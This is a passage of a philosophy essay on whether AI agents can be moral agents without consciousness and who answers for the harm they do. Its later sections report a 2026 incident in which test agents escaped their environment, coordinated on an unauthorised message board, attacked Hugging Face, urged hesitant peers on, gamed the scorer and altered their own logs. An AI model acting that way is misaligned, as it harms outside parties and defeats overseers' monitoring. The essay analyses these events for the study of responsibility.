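Moor's scheme allows a machine to be an explicit ethical agent, one that works out what is right in many kinds of situation, without being conscious. Many philosophers deny that this is possible, because they think anything that truly understands right and wrong, or freely chooses between them, must be conscious, meaning that its experiences feel a certain way to it, as a toothache does to a person. If they are right, showing that Anna's agent acts from its principles is not enough to show that it is a moral agent, because it must also be conscious.

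### Himma's argument

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), Himma counts people and dogs as agents because they are intentional beings that perform acts. A tree isn't an agent, because growing leaves isn't an act. A moral agent must also be accountable for its behaviour, which Floridi and Sanders call being responsible. He thinks accountability requires two capacities.

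One requirement is free choice, which requires at least that the agent itself directly cause what it does. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him so angry that he cannot resist acting on his anger, he has not freely chosen what he does next.

The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities:

- to form and use moral concepts, such as "wrong" and "permissible";
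- to grasp basic principles, for example that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- to pick out the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that a gun is loaded and points at somebody's head;
- to apply principles correctly to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

Himma then argues that both capacities presuppose consciousness, and that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. A computer could therefore be a moral agent only if it were conscious.

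| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| An agent is an intentional being that performs acts | conceptual |
| A moral agent is an agent that is accountable for what it does | conceptual; Floridi and Sanders reject it |
| Accountability requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong | conceptual |
| A particular system has these capacities | partly testable |
| These capacities presuppose consciousness | conceptual and disputed; no test of behaviour could confirm it |
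| Praise and blame make sense only for conscious beings | a claim about what praise and blame are for |

Himma concedes that his conditions don't explicitly mention consciousness. All four parts of moral knowledge are abilities, and an examiner can test for an ability without knowing whether the system being tested feels anything. Anna's agent would probably do well on questions about guns and fires, given how highly people rated GPT-4's moral evaluations. To deny it moral knowledge, Himma would have to say that it only seems to have these abilities and explain what is missing.

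The drug example doesn't help him, because the drugged man is conscious throughout but has lost the power to resist. An agent that obeys every hidden instruction like the pharmacy's is rather like that man, while an agent that recognises the trick and carries on with Anna's request has more control over what it does. A security tester can measure this difference in control, which may have nothing to do with feelings.

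The point about pride and shame is stronger. Locking up Anna's agent as punishment would be absurd, and thanking it would give it no pleasure if it feels nothing. But this shows only that some of our responses would be pointless, not that the agent failed to understand what it was doing or that it did nothing wrong.

### Meaning, empathy and moral zombies

Friedman and Kahn argued in 1992 that intentionality requires experiencing psychological states, according to Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). If so, a machine without experiences has no intentional states and never performs an act, so it fails Himma's first condition.

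Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* bases its argument on meaning instead. He defines information as data with meaning. Any real situation has endless features, and somebody must select the ones that matter before there are any data to process. A stone, for example, can serve as a weapon only for a creature that sees it as one. Stahl thinks that grasping meaning requires, among other things, a physical existence and a place in the world. Moral reasoning needs meaningful information because it has to fit a general theory to a particular situation. He concluded in 2004 that computers in their current form were not candidates for moral agency, and he expected this problem to show up if they attempted a moral Turing test.

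Stahl's description fits Anna's old filter, which treated "appointment" as a string of letters with a score. It fits a language model less well, because the model can pick out the one fact that matters in a long message, that the scan is now earlier, and GPT-4 has passed the comparative version of the moral Turing test. If Stahl replied that the model does all this without grasping any meaning, he would be accepting that a system can do well on the test without grasping meaning, and he would need another reason to think that moral agency requires it.

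Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, sets out what he calls the organic view. On this view, a moral agent needs *empathic rationality*, which requires *sentience*, the capacity to feel, and only a system with a biologically based way of organising and maintaining itself can be sentient. Current kinds of computer system, however clever, are therefore unlikely to be moral agents. Torrance says the view may be wrong but deserves to be taken seriously. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly tie agency to self-maintenance, which is easier to observe than sentience. Even if engineers built a robot that repaired and fuelled itself, we wouldn't know how to find out whether it felt anything.

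Véliz (2021) bases her argument in *Moral zombies* on the zombie from the philosophy of mind, an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that behaves exactly as we do but experiences nothing. A *moral zombie* would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without ever feeling kind or guilty. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such a creature and that it could do good and harm, but she denies that it would be a moral agent. Doing harm is not enough, since a hurricane can do harm too. She regards algorithms as something like moral zombies, although they match us only in some tasks.

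Véliz argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons, and that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them. In her view, nothing can matter to a being that doesn't feel, and an AI's "value" is at most a weighted item on a list. A robot that carries a woman's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, since it has no desire to spare her and no idea what aching arms feel like. If a zombie takes its foot off yours when you say that it hurts, Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason. She concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents would have to be full ethical agents, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond well to them without sentience.

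Some of Véliz's evidence is about programs that can't consider reasons in any sense. She describes algorithms that find poor and anxious people so that expensive, low-quality colleges can advertise to them. These algorithms can't wonder whether this is wrong, and nobody can persuade them to stop. But Anna's language-model agent may stop deleting hospital mail because Anna has explained why the mail matters. Véliz can reply that the agent still doesn't care about Anna. That may well be true, but she would then have to defend the claim about caring without relying on examples of what algorithms can't do.

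Véliz also mentions psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent but show no remorse or sympathy and, in her view, cannot appreciate morality. Their case is good evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, but not that sentience is necessary, because psychopaths are sentient. If they aren't moral agents, then being able to feel pain and pleasure isn't enough either.

Her greater worry, like Johnson's, is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape responsibility. That worry has no bearing on whether algorithms are moral agents.

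### A robot that feels nothing

Semler's reply begins with a thought experiment in which engineers recruit philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give the robot any capacity except consciousness, and the question is whether they could succeed.

Semler is careful about what the robot lacks. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience that feels like something from the inside. *Access consciousness* means only that information in one part of a mind is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. She thinks that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the robot has it, as a zombie would. She then argues that the robot could have four capacities:

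1. *Action.* Intentional actions come from beliefs, desires and intentions, which often don't feel like anything. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe this. Thea can want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, without any feeling of longing.
2. *Moral concepts.* Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough. A being that has never felt pain can know that people in pain want it to stop, that it affects how they behave and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.
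3. *Responsiveness to moral reasons.* The robot must notice morally relevant facts, count them for or against an action, and act differently when the facts are different. If it is dividing money between two people, for example, it should divide the money differently on learning that one of them stole from the other. It can learn such facts from a report, without feeling anything.
4. *Moral understanding.* Semler takes this from the philosopher Alison Hills as a set of abilities. They include following an explanation of why something is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

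The robot uses information from other sources in place of feelings, along with the ability to reason about that information and *cognitive empathy*, which means representing what other people feel without feeling it too. It also needs a motive to act, and Semler suggests this could be a desire that others are well off. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it gets no pleasure from satisfying them.

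Semler's discussion of action is less conclusive than it looks. Kaitlyn's belief shows that a conscious person can have beliefs she doesn't feel, but not that something which has never felt anything could have beliefs. Unfelt beliefs might depend on conscious experience as IOUs depend on cash. People can trade IOUs for weeks without cashing one, but the IOUs would be worthless if nobody could ever cash them. The main theories of belief do support Semler, since they explain belief by representation, behaviour or causal role, none of which obviously involves feeling.

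Semler's best example is the octopus. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, and why, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. So this understanding doesn't seem to come from our own experience of pain. Véliz would reply that we have at least felt some pain. She doesn't require us to have felt every kind, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler admits that all the people in her examples are conscious, and that her claim about a being with no experience is partly speculative. But she asks why a small amount of feeling should make such a difference, when we can learn so little from it about most of what other people go through.

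Véliz has a partial answer. When a child burns her hand, the badness of the pain is part of how it feels, so she doesn't have to infer it from the effects. A robot might know every fact about burns and still miss what makes them worth preventing. Semler would say that the robot knows burns are bad, and that this is all it needs to act well. Neither seems likely to convince the other, because they disagree about whether there is anything more to know.

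Semler is more successful against Himma. His four abilities are quite similar to her capacities, and she shows in some detail how a being without feelings might have them, so he would have to explain why consciousness is needed. She accepts that her argument won't persuade people who base their theories of responsibility on emotions, and Himma's remark about pride and shame fits those theories. Consciousness therefore looks more plausible as a condition for deserving blame than as a condition for acting on moral reasons.

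Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that current language models and reinforcement-learning systems don't qualify as moral agents. On her account, they lack mental states, both on theories based on interpretable behaviour and on theories based on internal representations, and so cannot act intentionally. They also have only minimal moral competence. She distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, who can also properly be held responsible. She rejects current systems because they lack capacities, not feelings, so better systems could in principle meet her conditions.

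### Thermometers and sampled tokens

A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature of a room only because people built the device and know how to read it, so its intentionality is *derived*. If a woman sees a dog in her yard and thinks "there is a dog", her thought is about the dog whether or not anybody interprets it, so its intentionality is *intrinsic*. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, adds that if there is no dog the woman is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with the wrong reading is faulty. The intentionality that Johnson attributes to computers would be derived, because it comes from their design.

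Keshet argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

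Keshet supports the fourth step by pointing to how models sample tokens. Sampling can produce different answers to the same request, but Keshet denies that the model has chosen between them, because it does not compare the alternatives or endorse the result when it samples. He says the same of reasoning models that write out several solutions and pick the most common one.

Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, which is also why Floridi and Sanders can't get freedom from nondeterminism. But this shows only that if Anna's agent makes choices, it doesn't make them in the draw. Suppose its probability of deleting a message from the hospital is 0.9 when the message advertises a fundraising dinner and 0.01 when it says that a scan appointment has moved. The draw explains why the agent occasionally deletes the wrong message, but not why the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01. That fall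 looks much more like a response to a reason.

Keshet answers that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern the model's behaviour. The two are compatible, however, because a network might respond to reasons through the correlations it has learned. A nurse who has seen hundreds of infected wounds also relies on learned correlations when she decides that a patient needs a doctor, and the redness of the wound is still her reason.

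His evidence about promises is more interesting. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and Keshet claims that it cannot reconcile the two. Showing it both answers could test that. Still, somebody who defended whichever side you asked for, and acted accordingly, would not seem committed to either. Anna could look for commitment by checking whether her agent keeps to a principle when a different one would be more convenient.

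### Rewards, images and tools

Keshet describes training as predicting the next token of human text, always from the correct preceding tokens. He writes that sampling plays no part in it, and that the model learns without generating text of its own or correcting itself. This is true of the early stage of training. If the text has token *v* after context *c*, training adjusts the weights *w* to reduce

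L(w) = −log p_w(v | c)

which rewards the model for expecting what a person actually wrote. Reinforcement works differently. The model samples its own attempts at a task, and each attempt *a* receives a reward R(a), such as 1 if a piece of code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average reward:

J(w) = Σ_a p_w(a | c) R(a)

Sampling is now part of training. Attempts that worked become more likely, so the model learns from the results of what it did. Keshet's claim that the training objective captures only regularities in language no longer holds, because whether code runs doesn't depend on what people tend to write.

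This weakens the support for Keshet's fourth step but doesn't refute the step. People still write the tests, and a model that finds a way to cheat gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. A defender of intrinsic intentionality could therefore say the standard of success belongs to the testers. But people didn't choose what feels pleasant or painful to them, and we don't conclude that their desires belong to evolution.

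The contrast between being mistaken and being faulty also becomes less clear. A thermometer never checks its reading against the room, but an agent that writes a program, sees it fail and changes the line that caused the failure treats its earlier work as wrong. Keshet would ask whether the earlier work is wrong *for the agent*. If that phrase refers to how things seem from the inside, we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour.

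Keshet also uses the *symbol grounding problem*, which he takes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If a system defines its symbols only in terms of other symbols, it is hard to see how they could mean anything to it. Keshet cites studies in which models that process images or sound were influenced too much by text and described things that weren't there. This shows that their grounding is imperfect, but people also sometimes see what they expect to see. Tools also connect an agent's symbols to things outside language. When Anna's agent lists her messages and deletes the fourteenth, the number in the tool call refers to a particular message, and that message disappears.

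But a thermometer is extremely well grounded, because its reading depends directly on the temperature. If it still lacks intrinsic intentionality, then grounding isn't enough, and adding cameras and tools to a language model won't be enough either. Keshet thinks the thermometer and the language model both lack a subject for whom the reading or the sentence means something.

### The same description of a brain

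We could describe a brain the way Keshet describes a model. Each neuron combines signals from other neurons and becomes more or less likely to fire, learning changes the strength of the connections, and the whole system turns sensory signals into muscle movements. This description also leaves out reasons, commitments and a point of view, yet people have them. Their absence from Keshet's description therefore doesn't show that a model lacks them.

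Keshet can avoid this result because he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. But then describing next-token sampling isn't enough to show that a model lacks it, and he needs to identify a further difference between models and brains. Véliz suggests bodily responses to emotion, such as a faster heartbeat when we are excited and gooseflesh when we are awestruck. Torrance suggests biological self-maintenance. Nobody has shown that intentionality depends on either.

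As with Johnson's intendings, we can be more confident about other people than about Anna's agent because other people are built like us, but that similarity doesn't settle the matter.

### What models can report about themselves

Keshet says there is no evidence of models attributing actions to themselves. An engineer could look for such evidence by adding to the record of Anna's agent a deletion that Anna made herself, then asking the agent what it had done. If the agent claimed the deletion as its own, it would be relying on the record, like someone who knows what she did last summer only from her diary.

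A stricter test would change the activity inside the network. The engineer records the pattern of activity that the word "hospital" produces, adds it while the model is processing text about something else, and asks whether the model detects anything unusual. She adds nothing in half the trials, then counts how often the model reports the added idea and how often it reports one that isn't there. The model must report something unusual before it mentions hospitals, since otherwise it might only be reacting to a strange word in its own answer. If it succeeded much more often than chance, its reports would depend to some extent on its internal states, which would count against Keshet's claim that its computations involve no self-reference.

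A self-report test would tell us very little about consciousness. In Semler's terms, it tests access, meaning whether information about a state is available to the process that writes the report. A philosophical zombie would pass as easily as its conscious human twin. A dog would fail because it can't report anything, but hardly anyone concludes that dogs feel no pain. What a language model says about its feelings is even weaker evidence, because it has learned from many human descriptions of feelings and could imitate them whether or not it had any.

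Self-reports can be more informative about whether a model's moral knowledge guides its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between what Mythos 5 called harmful and what it did. Even if consciousness is irrelevant, this gap counts against the model's being responsive to moral reasons as Semler defines it. It also shows why correct answers to Himma's questions about guns and fires would not be enough.

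Behdadi and Munthe think the debate has become stuck between standard and functionalist conceptions of moral agency. They would rather ask how far we should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. Véliz finds proposals to drop the question of whether a machine is a moral agent unsatisfying, because we ask it partly to find out whether somebody else must take responsibility for what the machine does. Semler keeps both questions. She thinks an artificial system could be a moral agent without consciousness and still be unable to play certain roles in the moral community. For instance, it might assess a compensation claim well but be the wrong choice to comfort the claimant.

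## Who answers for what the system does

Suppose Anna complains about her missed scan, and the company behind her agent replies that the agent is itself a moral agent. She would still want to know why the message disappeared, and she would still want the company to fix the fault and reimburse her for any private scan she has paid for in the meantime. The reply matters to her only if it changes who owes her these things. Johnson and Véliz fear that it would let the company escape responsibility. Another worry is that there may be nobody to hold responsible, because no human did anything wrong.

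### A lift that learns

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, set out this second worry in 2004. His argument has five steps:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible only for what she controls. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives its operator this control by telling her what the machine will do. She therefore answers for any harm it does while working as described, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
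3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them, then, has enough control to be responsible for its actions.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. It will therefore face more and more harms for which it can fairly blame nobody.

The second step is familiar from everyday life. If a man burns down his house with a candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame its maker.

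In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and that any system that learns by trial and error will make some errors. The programmer of Anna's old filter could say much the same.

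One of the examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, doesn't support the argument. Its designers knowingly accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. When a false alarm frightens a healthy patient, nobody has lost control of the program, and we can ask the designers to defend their choice.

The third step also fails to distinguish predicting a particular outcome from predicting how often such outcomes will occur. Suppose a company's agents delete five million messages a day, and each deletion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something important. The company can expect to lose about 500 important messages a day, even though nobody can predict which ones. Matthias dismisses such figures because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But we blame a drunk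 driver for taking a risk even though she can't predict whether she will hit anyone, or whom. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, and although he calls this a different point, it may be the main one in Anna's case.

Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) similarly replies that if a gap in responsibility ever opens, it will be because people decided to use a technology without knowing how it would behave, not because the technology was complex. This seems right about where to look for responsibility, but many different people could be responsible. In the article's example of a robot that finds its way around a hospital, engineers have to test the robot, the hospital has to train the staff who operate it, and whoever buys it has to check that it fits the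 hospital's procedures.

The remaining gap is smaller. If the company tested its agent properly, warned Anna about the risk and kept deleted mail for thirty days, and she still lost an important message, perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias describes a similar case, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. No one is responsible, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance. Unlike the sandstorm, though, the agent is something a company chose to run and earns money from. That is a reason to make the company pay even if it did nothing wrong, as many legal systems do with the keeper of a dangerous animal. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes this solution easy to miss.

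### Putting a person in charge

Matthias points out that it is often impossible to close the gap by having a person approve whatever the machine does. The machine may be too fast for anyone to follow, or it may have information that its supervisor lacks. The cancer program exists because no expert is available to check it.

Even where people can supervise a system, their supervision can be ineffective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine who had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patients' safety. She ignored them and so failed to notice that the machine was about to give an overdose. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby ships had identified the plane correctly,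 but they did not challenge the Vincennes because they believed its automated defence system gave its crew better information than they had.

If Anna has to approve 200 deletions every morning, she will soon approve them without reading them. Blaming her for the loss of the hospital's message would then be the injustice Matthias wants to avoid, because she would be answering for a machine she didn't really control.

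### Repair, disconnection and deletion

Floridi and Sanders argue that if a system is accountable, as the source of the harm, we can deal with it directly without first finding a guilty person. They suggest three sanctions modelled on those for people. From mildest to harshest, these are to monitor and modify the system, to move it to a disconnected part of the network, and to delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already treat infected files in much the same way. Floridi wonders whether it is time to consider agencies for policing artificial agents.

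These are sensible things to do to a faulty program, but they achieve less than the human sanctions they resemble. A prison sentence may deter other people, and the prisoner may come to see that he did wrong. Deleting Anna's agent would not deter other agents or pay for her scan. Somebody also has to carry out the sanction. If the agent needs retraining, the company has a duty to retrain it, and the agent's accountability doesn't explain why that duty falls on the company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have complained that Floridi and Sanders's approach leaves open who must deal with misbehaving agents and make amends for the harm.

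Floridi still holds the makers of artificial agents responsible for what they create. But that responsibility comes from another part of his ethics, so someone could accept the sanctions on the agents and ignore the makers' responsibility.

### A program that rewrites its own rules

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* asks whether a program could change itself so much that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue as follows:

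1. If a program cannot modify the table that controls it, the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.
2. Suppose instead that the program can modify the whole table, and that it has its own versions of learning and intentionality. It may then meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.
3. Even so, the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility for its behaviour.

The last step needs support, since the designer didn't write the program's final rules. The best support is that she chose to let the program rewrite them. She could have fixed part of the table, tested how the rules change, or kept the program away from anything important until she knew more. If she did none of this, her ignorance of the final rules results from her own choices. The argument is weaker against a designer who took every reasonable precaution. It also has to be extended to cover several designers.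 One company may have trained the model behind Anna's agent and another may have written the scaffold, while Anna's complaints have filled the memory file.

Grodzinsky and her colleagues' conclusion is consistent with the program also being a moral agent. Two thieves who steal a piano together are each fully guilty, and in the same way, a designer would be no less responsible if the program were responsible too. So calling a system a moral agent does not logically excuse anyone. The fear is that people will use the phrase as an excuse anyway, and only actual cases can show how justified that fear is.

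### What HAL would need

In the essay *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in 1997, Dennett (2020) asks what a machine would need to deserve blame itself. HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the crew when it faces disconnection.

In English and American law, murder requires a guilty mind. Dennett points out that a guilty mind requires purposes and beliefs but not remorse, since nobody excuses a murderer for being cold-blooded. He thinks the chess computer Deep Blue already had rudimentary purposes and beliefs. He also credits Deep Blue, rather than its programmers, with beating the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, because none of the programmers had found the winning moves. For Dennett, moral responsibility requires more than this, including some understanding of human life. A machine would also need *higher-order intentionality*, which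 means beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. It could then notice and criticise how it thinks, and learn to think differently.

Dennett expected a machine to get this understanding by growing up in a body among people, since programmers would need hundreds of person-centuries to write it all down. Language models have acquired much knowledge about human life from text, a route he doesn't discuss. This doesn't undermine his argument, because he thought a body was necessary only in practice.

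A machine that met these conditions might still have an excuse, and Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress. To tell brainwashing from ordinary education, he asks whether new evidence and good arguments can still change the agent's mind. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that every designed agent is like a manipulated human being and so cannot be responsible. Gudmunsen replies in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that the mainstream theories of responsibility do not rule out designed agents. Dennett's question is more useful than either general answer, because we can ask it about a particular system.

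HAL's best defence is probably duress. Dennett adds that the astronaut who disables HAL commits assault, not murder, because he removes its memory modules intact and someone could put them back. HAL may not have understood this, and if so, we might blame its trainers for never telling it. Floridi and Sanders treat disconnection as a milder sanction and deletion as a harsher one. For Dennett, the two would differ as a coma differs from death, if the machine is the kind of thing one can assault.

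### Seven hundred agents and one company

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove the attack, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. At OpenAI's request, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators found that 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them later joined the attack.

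This looks at first like an example of Matthias's gap. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not initially know that they had. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It discovered on 20 July that its own agents were behind the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

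But people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, and also found forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. So the company could have foreseen this kind of harm, though not the victim or the date. The problem of many hands fits the case better than Matthias's gap, because the people who made the decision lacked knowledge that others in the company had.

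People had also made choices that encouraged the behaviour. The test contained 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

OpenAI concludes that hard tasks with no safe way to give up were one of the main causes. The agents could also use an enormous amount of computation and had weaker safeguards than the company's public products. Training had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating, which OpenAI says may have contributed. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's conclusion fits these facts well, because the designers chose the tasks, rewards and safeguards, even though the agents found methods that nobody had given them.

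Floridi and Sanders are right that a search for one guilty engineer would probably have been fruitless, but it was also unnecessary, because the company as a whole could be held accountable. A company can explain what happened, pay for damage and change its procedures, and Floridi and Sanders already count companies as agents. This removes much of the reason to hold the machines accountable.

This case gives only limited support to the fear that talk of machine agency excuses the machines' makers. OpenAI did write of dangerous actions "that no human directed", which is true and would make a convenient excuse, but the same account describes failures in the company's own monitoring and training. Treating the agents as having aims also helped the investigators. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and that the most common motive they found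 for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. This finding would be hard to describe without mentioning aims, and it helps engineers prevent a repeat. Still, most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI or from investigators who got their data from OpenAI. The company also left the agents' prompt out of its technical report, though the prompt might show how clearly it had told them what was off limits.

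OpenAI's response was close to the measures Floridi and Sanders list. It stopped the test runs, quarantined the research model's weights and brought forward training meant to make its models behave better. But the quarantine applies to the model rather than to the 700 agents, so it also stops agents on the same model that never joined the attack. That would be unjust as a punishment but is reasonable as maintenance. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, is now on general release with safeguards it lacked during the test.

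The agents also come close to meeting Dennett's conditions for blame. One wrote that the group had drifted from its original task, which is at least a thought about its own aims. Another noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, and weighed this against its goal of finding the solution. Agents also altered the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer, and Dennett holds that higher-order intentionality brings with it the opportunity to deceive. This evidence isn't conclusive, because what an agent writes may not be what caused its actions.

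If the agents were candidates for blame, their training would offer some defence, since rewarding cheating is a little like brainwashing. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not harm real systems and paused, after which another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The pause weakens the defence because it suggests that the agent could still respond to reasons. The deadline does not amount to duress, since the agent seems to have faced nothing worse than failing a test.

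### Dividing up responsibility

Hugging Face needed an explanation and better security from whoever could provide them, so it would matter little to the company whether the agents were blameworthy. Behdadi and Munthe's 2020 proposal suits this situation because it replaces the question of whether a system is a moral agent with the question of how far to include it in our practices of responsibility. The answer may well differ between practices, as it does with Anna's missed scan.

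| Practice | Anna's agent | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | can give its reasons and supply its records | can check those reasons against the records |
| Putting things right | can save a note about hospital mail | can retrain the model or limit its permissions |
| Paying compensation | cannot, since it owns nothing | can |
| Apologising | can write an apology | can apologise and bear a cost |
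| Accepting punishment | gains and learns little from it | may take more care to avoid a fine |

The agent has a real part in the first two practices and hardly any in the others. The proposal doesn't settle the older questions, though. Whether an apology from the agent is worth anything depends partly on whether the agent can care about Anna, and Véliz denies that it can. The table also depends on the records being accurate. Technology and Society recommends deciding who answers for what early in a technology's development, and mentions monitoring systems that help to trace the causes of an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with their own logs, so such records need to be kept where an agent can't alter them.

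Joanna Bryson goes further and treats moral agency as a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions. A society might give computers this status as a short cut when it is hard to work out who should answer for a harm, but she sees no coherent reason to build machines that compete with people for it. The short cut would mostly benefit whoever would otherwise have to pay. A company that lets its agent take Anna's complaint at three in the morning doesn't gain this benefit if a person must check the agent's answer when she asks and the company still owes her the refund.
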